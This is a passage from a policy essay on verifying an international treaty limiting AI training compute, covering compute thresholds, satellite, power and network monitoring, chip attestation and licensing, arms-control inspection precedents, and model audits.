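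Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a thousand of them at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Over thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform about 10²⁴ FLOP.

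The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. The owner of a legal, undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitored level fairly easily, in about 18 days at 40% utilisation, but would need about five years to reach the banned level.

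MIRI's own estimates, 7.3 days and two years, assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit number format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in the 16-bit format used above. A treaty would have to specify how to count operations in different formats, or a developer could halve its declared total by switching formats. The draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

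Other proposals set much looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training compute: MIRI's at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each ceiling at 40% utilisation.

| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
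| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

All of these limits use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and compute is easier to define and measure. However, developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. Some models also perform better when they use more compute to answer a question, which a limit on training doesn't capture.

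In response, MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods and allow officials to lower the limits. Both measures would make the treaty more intrusive over time. A government that accepts a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP should expect pressure to accept a lower one, which would bring closer monitoring.

### Satellites and power meters

Satellite monitoring requires no help from the inspected state. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most undisguised data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, which draw about 10 megawatts. The main clue is cooling equipment, because such a site needs an array of cooling towers or large water chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since a site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.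 One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size.

A single cluster too small for satellites to find would need about eight years to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's ceiling in a month. Satellites might therefore provide much of the verification for a loose limit, while a strict one requires access to records, buildings or the chips themselves.

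A cheat could evade even a loose limit by using several sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split a run between data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, ten hidden clusters of 9,000 chips each could together reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under a year. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a determined state might hide even 100,000 chips at one site, although this would be difficult.

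Electricity use gives a better indication than satellite images of what a site's chips are computing. When thousands of chips train one model, they work in step, and the site's power draw rises and falls with each round of calculation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that tracks this rhythm. At two or more readings per second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per round worked well. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result.

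Ansari had complained in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The simulation provides some rates, but nobody has yet shown that they are accurate for a real data centre.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work, such as answering users' prompts. The model flagged any activity that looked different from those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

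The experiment used a single chip and a very small AI model, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a frontier training run. It also depended on a baseline recorded by the verifying party while the chip ran only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Someone would have to supervise the recording, probably in person.

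### Statements signed by the chip

A chip can also report on itself through attestation. In the approach Baker and colleagues describe, a feature called secure boot checks that the chip's basic software is an approved version when the chip starts. That software then records what the chip runs, and the chip signs the record much as it would sign its reply in a location check. A certificate might state, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data.

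A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine secrets without showing them to each other. The host supplies an encrypted model and the verifying party supplies an encrypted test. Both parties can inspect the program that will handle the model and the test, and only that program can decrypt them. The chip then releases the result, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail".

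Attestation involves two kinds of key. The chip uses a signing key, which never leaves it, only to certify what has happened. The other key is used to approve the chip's basic software, and whoever holds it can decide what the chip can do. The manufacturer usually holds this key today, so under a treaty between the United States and China, an American company would often approve the software for chips in China. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifying party could take over the approval, but this might only replace a foreign company with a foreign government.

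Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all released or announced some form of confidential computing. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand a determined state, since individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. Owners often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

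Meters inside the chip that count its operations would be more useful for enforcing a FLOP limit, but they would take longer to put in place. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

### Fingerprints of network traffic

Equipment outside the chip avoids some of these problems because the parties can design it for security and add it to existing data centres. It could, for example, record a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of all network traffic, just as a state could fingerprint its list of chips without revealing it.

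*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would intercept every link between a data centre and the outside world, and send only hashes of the traffic to the verifying party over a separate optical fibre. The host would keep the original data and any encryption keys. A splitter on the fibre would give the host a copy of the signal, so that it could confirm that only hashes were being sent.

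The verifying party would later choose some of the hashes at random and ask the host to produce the matching data for a confidential check. It wouldn't need to examine much. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one false record in 3,200 random checks would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

The result doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic, so the method could work for very large data centres.

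Nobody has demonstrated the complete device, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a prototype in a few months. The design relies on the gateway being the only way out for data, so someone would have to guard the building against hidden cables and transmitters. The gateway also would not stop a host from training a secret model and keeping it inside. To detect that, the verifying party would need further sensors or taps on the links between the chips.

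The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a broader system that includes such measures. The goal is for verification to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The draft also notes that a mismatched hash might be evidence of cheating, but could also result from a software fault or a cosmic ray that altered one bit of memory. Unless the parties agree in advance how to tell the difference, any technical fault could start a diplomatic crisis.

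### A neutral data centre

Once the verifying party asks for the data behind a hash, the two sides need somewhere to examine it. The data might include an unreleased model or a military customer's questions, so the host won't simply hand it over. The verifying party may also want to hide its tests, in case the host trains a model to pass them.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. The host sends in its data in encrypted form, and the centre checks that the data match hashes the verifying party already holds. The centre then runs the verifying party's secret tests and releases only the result both sides agreed to disclose, so neither side sees the other's secrets.

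The scheme can obtain its hashes from confidential computing on the host's chips or from new devices in the host's network. Using both would give the parties two independent checks. Harack and colleagues think companies could design and install the network devices in as little as several months, though they acknowledge many open questions about cost and scale. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

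The centre's location would affect sovereignty even if its technology worked perfectly. If it were in a third country, the host would have to let its most valuable data cross the border, though in encrypted form. If it were on one party's soil, that government could seize it or cut off its power. The working draft avoids this choice by doing the checks at the monitored facility, so confidential data never leave. This should be easier for the host to accept, but the verifying party would need stronger protection against interference with its equipment.

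| Method | What goes in | What the verifying party gets | Who holds the keys | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Visible light and heat from the site | Images | No keys needed | In use |
| Power sensors | Electricity use of a chip or site | A power or current record | Verifying party controls the probe | Tested on one chip, simulated for whole sites |
| Attestation | Record of what the chip runs | Signed statement | Signing key in the chip, software approval usually with the manufacturer | Partly available, but probably hackable |
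| Network gateway | All traffic in and out | Hashes | Host keeps the data and decryption keys | Design only |
| Neutral data centre | Host's encrypted data and secret tests | Agreed result | Only the agreed program can decrypt | Proposal |

### The difference between a sensor and an off-switch

Every method in the table gives the verifying party information, but none, except possibly attestation, lets it tell the host what to do. The host lets some data cross its border, but it has agreed to what the data contains and could stop the flow by breaking the agreement. It also promises not to tamper with equipment that a foreign party controls. This is a small loss of Westphalian sovereignty.

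Unlike monitoring, a remote off-switch gives an outsider power over equipment on the state's territory. In Krasner's terms, a treaty body that may order a data centre to shut down has authority, but the host's officials still control the power supply and can refuse. If the body can disable the chips remotely, it has control as well. The off-switch also weakens the host's domestic sovereignty, because the government can no longer guarantee public services that depend on those chips.

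An operating licence can have the same effect without a shutdown command. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of tiny security circuits on each chip track a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence signed with the licensing authority's key. If a foreign authority held that key, it could stop the chips by not issuing new licences. A broken communications link or a diplomatic quarrel might have the same result as a deliberate sanction.

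Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. MIRI's draft lists remote deactivation among the possible verification methods, for use when the treaty's council can't confirm compliance. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed, so each could block a shutdown of its own chips. Other treaty members, such as India or France, would have no such veto and would therefore give up far more sovereignty.

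Licences would still help against hidden data centres, which are the hardest violation to detect, because chips that need regular permission to run would soon become useless there. Baker and colleagues recognise this advantage but worry that an adversary could abuse the power to withhold permission. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

They also describe a way to get much of the benefit without giving a foreign power a veto. The host would keep a small, known set of its own chips that issued licences to all the others, and the verifying party would monitor that set's communications. A hidden data centre would still have to request licences, so the verifying party would learn about it, but only the host could refuse a licence. This method would require the host to give up much less Westphalian sovereignty than a foreign-held key would, though states would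 have to respond to violations through diplomacy.

### What states have accepted before

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to be monitored in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I interim agreement, which limited their missile forces. Both agreements relied on national technical means, which are satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools that a state uses without the other side's help. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's tools or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Neither hosted foreign equipment, and each kept the data it collected.

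Both governments found this arrangement acceptable and repeated the promise in later treaties, including START I in 1991. START I also required them to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. An AI agreement could easily copy the 1972 promise, for instance by forbidding states to disguise a data centre's cooling equipment. Regular reports from power sensors would be closer to the exchange of missile data.

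The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 went further by providing for an international network of 321 stations that detect the shock waves, sounds and radioactive particles from nuclear explosions. The host states own and operate the stations. The data go to a centre in Vienna, and every member has a right to see them. Most of the network is running, even though the treaty has not entered into force. The United States and China both host stations despite never having ratified it.

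Because host countries own the stations, the network is easier for them to accept but also easier to interrupt. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped sending data. Russia replied that sharing the data was voluntary. The loss was tolerable because stations in other countries can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. But no sensor in a neighbouring country can replace a power sensor in a data centre.

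The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest comparison, because its equipment is inside the facilities it monitors. Scher and colleagues quote agency figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or moved nuclear material. The equipment produces over a million pieces of encrypted data. The agency normally holds this data itself and must protect the host's commercial secrets, so rival governments don't receive the recordings.

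Many states accept the IAEA's monitoring, but not all on the same terms. States without nuclear weapons must accept it on all their nuclear material if they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept it only voluntarily and only at selected civilian sites. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, are among these five, so they have never allowed the IAEA to monitor their weapons programmes in this way.

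Iran's case shows that a host state can restrict camera monitoring on its territory. In February 2021, during a dispute over American sanctions, Iran let some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras keep running but withheld the recordings. In June 2022 it had 27 cameras removed. The agency could no longer monitor important parts of the nuclear programme, but Iran's nuclear equipment kept working. If a foreign authority had controlled the operating licence for that equipment, Iran would have risked a shutdown by ending the monitoring.

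## Inspectors inside data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors physical access to data centres can often substitute for remote monitoring technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit a site, count its chips, and install cameras to check that no chips are removed. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI would begin this way. They expect secure monitoring hardware to take two to five years to develop and another year or two to fit to existing chips. In the meantime, inspectors would have continuous access to the chips.

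On-site inspection is the form of verification that most obviously affects Westphalian sovereignty, because it puts foreign officials inside the host's buildings. No treaty has yet sent inspectors into data centres, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty has inspection rules detailed enough to adapt. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, and it banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

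### An inspection from start to finish

The host must first declare its chips so that inspectors have something to check. MIRI's draft gives each government 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. The INF parties exchanged similar data on their missiles and bases and updated it every six months, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

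The INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published online, gave the host state little notice of which site would be inspected. Inspectors flew to an agreed airport, such as Moscow or Washington, and could wait until they had landed to name the site. The host then had nine hours to get them there. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared data centre from an international airport within 12 hours.

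Short-notice inspections detect some violations better than others. A host would struggle to remove thousands of chips in nine hours, but it could stop a training run and delete the files in minutes. A surprise visit can therefore establish what hardware is present, but to learn how it was used, inspectors need records that the host made earlier and cannot alter.

The INF host also had some control over which inspectors and equipment came in. Each side proposed lists of up to 200 inspectors, and the other could object to individuals. At the airport, escorts examined the team's equipment to confirm that it could be used only for inspection. Between visits, the equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. Similar precautions would be essential at a data centre, where a device for reading serial numbers might also be able to copy data.

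Escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout and decided how they travelled. A normal team had at most ten members and 24 hours at the site, or 32 if the escorts agreed. Inspectors could measure and weigh objects, but they couldn't use their own cameras. If they wanted a photograph, an escort took it and each side kept a print.

At a data centre, the team's first job would be to compare the chips with the register. It would not need to check them all. If *m* chips are missing and the team checks a random fraction *f* of the declared positions, its chance of finding at least one gap is roughly:

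1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Suppose the host has declared 20,000 chips and secretly moved 200 of them. The team would have a 95% chance of finding a gap after checking about 300 positions. If the host had moved only 17 H100s, the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would require it to declare, the team would have to check about 3,200 positions for the same chance. Five pairs of inspectors doing those checks over 24 hours would have just over two minutes per chip. They might also have to run some chips, because a broken or dummy chip would look like a working one.

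Inspectors would then look for tampering. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the IAEA checking the uniquely identified seals it uses on nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests also checking the chips' security and location features, and comparing the results with the site's usage reports.

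Reviewing records is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator records what its chips have done and the verifying party checks those records, partly by rerunning some of the work. The operator then tries to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The treaty's limit on training compute determines how complete the records must be. In 30 days, 20,000 H100s provide 14.4 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, takes about 690,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 4.8% of the total. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 95% of its chips' time every month. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a forbidden run would occupy the entire site for four years, so small gaps in the records would matter much less.

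Inspectors could learn something about how a data centre's chips are used just by examining the cables between them. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside it. The chips could still serve users but would be inefficient at large-scale training, and inspectors could verify the arrangement without seeing any code.

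At the end of an INF inspection, the team had four hours to complete a report at the site. The host could add written comments, and the team leader and an escort signed it. Unresolved questions went into the report with the relevant photographs. After a short-notice inspection, the team went back to the airport and left the country within 24 hours. MIRI's draft would also forbid inspectors to take away data or storage devices.

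### Routine, challenge and continuous inspection

A routine inspection checks a declared site. A challenge inspection checks a suspect site at short notice when another party requests it. In continuous inspection, inspectors stay at the site.

| | Routine | Challenge | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | Declared chips are present and intact on the day | Whether a suspect building contains undeclared chips | Chips, cables and sensors stay as they were between checks |
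| Main gap | Undeclared sites and activity between visits | Someone must first suspect the right building, and the host may have time to delete data | Activity at other sites |
| What the host accepts | Occasional visits to places it has listed | A visit to a place it never offered to open | Foreign officials living on its territory |

The INF Treaty used the first and third kinds. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. These covered only current and former missile sites that the other side had listed. Inspectors made further visits to confirm the initial data, watch missiles being destroyed and check that bases had closed. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 230 inspections in the first year.

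Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories for 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a Russian town where a factory assembled a permitted missile. One stage of that missile closely resembled a stage of the banned SS-20, so the Soviet Union could have hidden SS-20 production there. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing missile.

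The resident inspectors watched the gates and perimeter and did not work on the factory floor. At Votkinsk they could weigh and measure any vehicle that left. If the host declared that a vehicle contained a large missile, they could scan the container, and they could look inside eight times a year. START, the next nuclear treaty, extended the Americans' mission, according to The Moscow Times.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, START I, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, gave each side a combined 15 inspections a year to check updated data and visit suspect sites, with no more than two at any one facility. It also allowed continuous monitoring at some missile plants. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and up to eight were at sites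 with only non-deployed or converted systems. New START had no resident inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this was because continuous monitoring is expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then.

The IAEA works on a much larger scale, carrying out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Its routine inspections compare a country's nuclear material with its accounts. After Iraq was found to have run a secret weapons programme alongside inspected sites, the agency's board approved a Model Additional Protocol in 1997. In countries that adopt the protocol, inspectors can visit more places to look for undeclared material, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can sometimes enter,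 with two hours' notice, other buildings on a site they are already visiting.

### How Washington retreated in 1987

The INF rules were less intrusive than the United States had first proposed. In March 1987, American negotiators asked for inspections at "any time and place". The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the talks, writes that the Soviet government surprised the Americans by accepting. In April, Mikhail Gorbachev offered the American secretary of state, George Shultz, a more intrusive system than the United States was prepared to accept.

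In August, President Reagan approved a much weaker proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the proposal dropped the demand for continuous inspection of missile plants and sharply limited challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy had demanded a ban on challenge inspections wherever visitors might see sensitive intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their sensitive bases.

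Time reported that some American hard-liners had seen strict inspections as a way to make the Soviet Union reject the treaty. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association told the magazine that "nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be". A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors in an American missile factory "drove our people up the wall".

The administration also had a better argument. By then, the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate these missiles worldwide, so any that remained would be illegal and hard to support without factories and bases. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, developed this argument in a speech that December, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. He said that only inspections anywhere, at any time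 and without a right of refusal could offer hope of ruling that out, and he didn't think it was in America's interest to give Soviet inspectors the same right. But he argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train crews or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing.

The American objections seem to have been mainly about what Soviet inspectors might see, since the intelligence agencies had identified things they wanted to keep hidden. The final treaty fits that explanation. The United States let Soviet inspectors live in Utah for years with diplomatic immunity, but at a single plant that it had agreed to in advance and could prepare. If the presence of foreign officials had been the main problem, a resident mission should have been harder to accept than an occasional visit.

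Sovereignty may still have played some part, since Nitze spoke of ceding a right and American officials would have had to open places the Soviet Union chose. But secrecy concerns came up again in later negotiations. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because it might reveal proprietary information.

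The episode also gives reason not to take proposals at face value. A government that demands access to its rival's data centres may not have considered what the same inspections would be like at home. American support for inspections in Guizhou would be more credible if the companies and agencies with data centres in Virginia had already agreed to the same inspections there.

### What the host may hide

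Managed access is the main way to protect a host's secrets during inspections. The host may cover or withhold sensitive items, but it must still help the inspectors determine whether it is complying. By December 1987, the Soviet Union had accepted in principle that a future chemical weapons ban would include challenge inspections that states could not refuse. Paul Nitze, a US arms control adviser, said the American and Soviet governments were then working on how to protect unrelated secrets during these inspections.

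Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host can't refuse the inspection, although the governing council can vote to stop it. The host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also let the inspectors choose a sample of buildings to enter instead of opening all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

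No state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody knows how well one would work against an unwilling host. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, has instead relied on routine visits and separate missions to investigate alleged chemical attacks.

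The convention's timetable would also need to change for AI. The host may receive only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, but can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the suspect site. Traces of a chemical may survive four and a half days of cleaning, but in that time a host could delete a model, replace the logs and perhaps remove a small cluster of chips.

Some of the permitted precautions would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant hides commercial secrets while leaving the pipes and tanks in view, but at a data centre the inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. Managed access would therefore have to rely on other methods, such as covering screens and customer names while leaving serial numbers and cables visible, or running an agreed program that reports only whether the records match.

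The United States has a broader protection in its agreements with the IAEA. It chooses which civilian facilities to open to inspectors. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, also lets it refuse access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to associated places and information, and the United States decides when this exclusion applies.

This exclusion does little damage to nuclear verification because the United States is known to have nuclear weapons, and the inspections were never meant to show otherwise. An AI treaty would aim to limit what the United States and China do, so each side could use the same exclusion to exempt the data centres that worry the other. A narrower exclusion might let the host keep inspectors out of a military data hall if it accepted power sensors and sealed network connections there instead.

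### Does an inspector who can only look have authority?

Consent, quotas, escorts and refusal rights protect the host in different ways. Consent mainly protects its international legal sovereignty. The two INF parties negotiated as equals, and either could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The treaty describes withdrawal as an exercise of "national sovereignty". *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that many of the missiles were in third countries, which hadn't signed the treaty but had to agree before inspectors could enter. A government that hosts an American company's data centre could reasonably expect inspectors to need its agreement too.

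Quotas limit how often inspectors can visit. If one side had used all 185 of its short-notice inspections and stayed for 24 hours each time, its teams would have spent 185 days at the other's sites over 13 years. But a quota doesn't limit what inspectors can do once they arrive, and it doesn't protect a state from having inspectors stationed there permanently.

Escorts let the host control the inspectors' movements and see everything they see. This reduces the loss of Westphalian sovereignty and the risk of espionage. But escorts can steer inspectors away from evidence, so inspectors need the right to choose which racks and records to check.

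The right to refuse inspectors or inspections protects the host most, but it can also weaken verification most. Under the INF Treaty, a host could reject a particular inspector, or have one removed for breaking the rules, but it had no general right to turn away a team visiting a listed site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, START I had a similar rule for recalling inspectors. Letting a host refuse individuals does little harm to verification. If the host could refuse any inspection, it would keep its Westphalian sovereignty almost intact, but visits would prove nothing about the places it had closed.

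Even with all these protections, an inspector who can only look has some authority in Krasner's sense, because the host has acknowledged a right to enter. The host's own staff must also comply with the inspection. When Americans inspected a Soviet base under the INF Treaty, for example, no vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile could leave until the inspectors had checked it.

This authority was very limited. Inspectors had to obey local laws, stay out of the country's internal affairs and avoid disrupting the site. If the host destroyed a missile incorrectly, they could point out the rules to their escort but couldn't order anyone to follow them. They were immune from prosecution, and resident inspectors' homes were protected like diplomats' homes, but states grant such privileges to embassies without regarding it as a serious loss of sovereignty. The IAEA can't punish violations,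 but it reports them to its board, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

Such an inspection therefore involves a small loss of Westphalian sovereignty. It can also strengthen domestic sovereignty, because a government that must declare its data centres has to find out where they are and obtain the legal power to open private buildings to inspectors.

MIRI's draft would give inspectors much more power. Each monitored training run would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either could withhold approval or demand changes, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues compare the presence of inspectors to American meat regulation, under which slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors on site. But meat inspectors work for their own government, whereas a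 foreign inspector with the same power would be regulating another country's industry.

As with MIRI's off-switch, other countries would lose more than the United States and China, because a laboratory in France or Brazil would need permission from two foreign governments. Giving two governments this role would also be unusual for a treaty with many members. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other directly under 95% of bilateral treaties, while 47.4% of multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution.

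Separating inspection from permission would avoid much of this loss. Foreign or international inspectors could check whether a training run matched its declaration, and the national regulator could decide whether it went ahead. Belfield proposes something similar, with national governments regulating developers and an international agency monitoring the regulators. The disadvantage is that if a regulator approved a forbidden run, the inspectors could report it but not stop it, and the run might finish before other governments agreed on a response.

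### Why data centres are harder to inspect than missile bases

INF inspectors had no right to enter a room or open a container that was too small for a banned missile or its launcher, so the host could keep many of its secrets in smaller spaces. Inspectors in a data centre would have no similar test for chips because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

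A host could move military work elsewhere before each visit, but that would also give it a chance to hide a forbidden training run. MIRI's draft proposes more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. The draft acknowledges that some parties might see this as unfair. The treaty would also have to stop governments from labelling ordinary commercial data centres as sensitive.

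An inspector could also steal a model by copying it, whereas INF inspectors who measured a missile learned something about it but couldn't take it away. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. An inspector who smuggled out such a drive could give a rival government the product of an enormous investment, and the host could never be sure of getting every copy back.

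Inspection is better suited to limits on hardware than to bans on particular models, because the host could copy a model. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles, and a missile cut into pieces could not be used again. Inspectors could confirm the destruction of chips in much the same way. But if they watched an operator delete a forbidden model, they could not know whether another copy existed.

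Nitze's argument for accepting some hidden missiles is also weaker for AI. A government could train a secret model in a closed building and use it there for research or cyberattacks, without a test range or missile base and with few signs that satellites could detect. An AI agreement with a strict limit would therefore depend more on inspecting suspect sites, which the United States resisted in 1987 and no state has tried under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

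Keeping inspectors permanently at a large number of data centres would be difficult. Because one training run could span many sites, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to cover fairly small data centres, perhaps with around 5,000 chips. If each of 100 sites needed a team of 30, the size of the one at Votkinsk, the treaty would require 3,000 resident inspectors. By comparison, the OPCW's inspectorate has about 100 people, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

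Qualified staff would also be hard to find. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectors would also need frequent retraining because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work.

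Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore rely mainly on remote monitoring and send inspectors when the data look suspicious. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This would require fewer staff and might make challenge inspections easier to use. But a host would have to admit inspectors whenever the data crossed a set threshold, even if the alarm turned out to be false, so it would want a say in setting that threshold.

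Where remote monitoring isn't reliable enough, resident inspectors could still stay out of the machine halls most of the time. As at Votkinsk, they could watch the exits for departing chips and guard the equipment that records network traffic, and make a limited number of visits inside each year. The host would expose much less than if foreign officials worked beside its engineers every day. However, neither watching the exits nor recording network traffic would detect a forbidden model that never left the building, so the visits inside would have to include a check of what the chips had been used for.

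## Audits of AI models

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training by counting chips and checking logs, but an agreement may also restrict what a finished model can do. It might, for example, forbid the release of any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Enforcing that kind of restriction requires an audit, which examines the model and the developer's safety work. The depth of the audit mostly determines which secrets the developer exposes. The audit's effect on sovereignty depends more on who the auditor works for and whether the developer can refuse.

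### What an auditor can ask for

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals and the ability to train it further. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal workings. Besides access to the model, an auditor may also want documents, staff interviews and training records.

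| Request | What it can support as a finding | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The developer has made certain claims, and they are consistent | Nothing new |
| Queries | The model showed a dangerous ability, or didn't in these tests | Abilities of unreleased models |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | A dangerous tool and the weak points of its safeguards |
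| Internal records and staff interviews | Whether the developer follows its own rules | Incidents, plans and security arrangements |
| Training data and code | How the developer made the model | Much of the recipe for copying it |
| Weights | What happens inside the model, and whether it is the one in use | The finished product |

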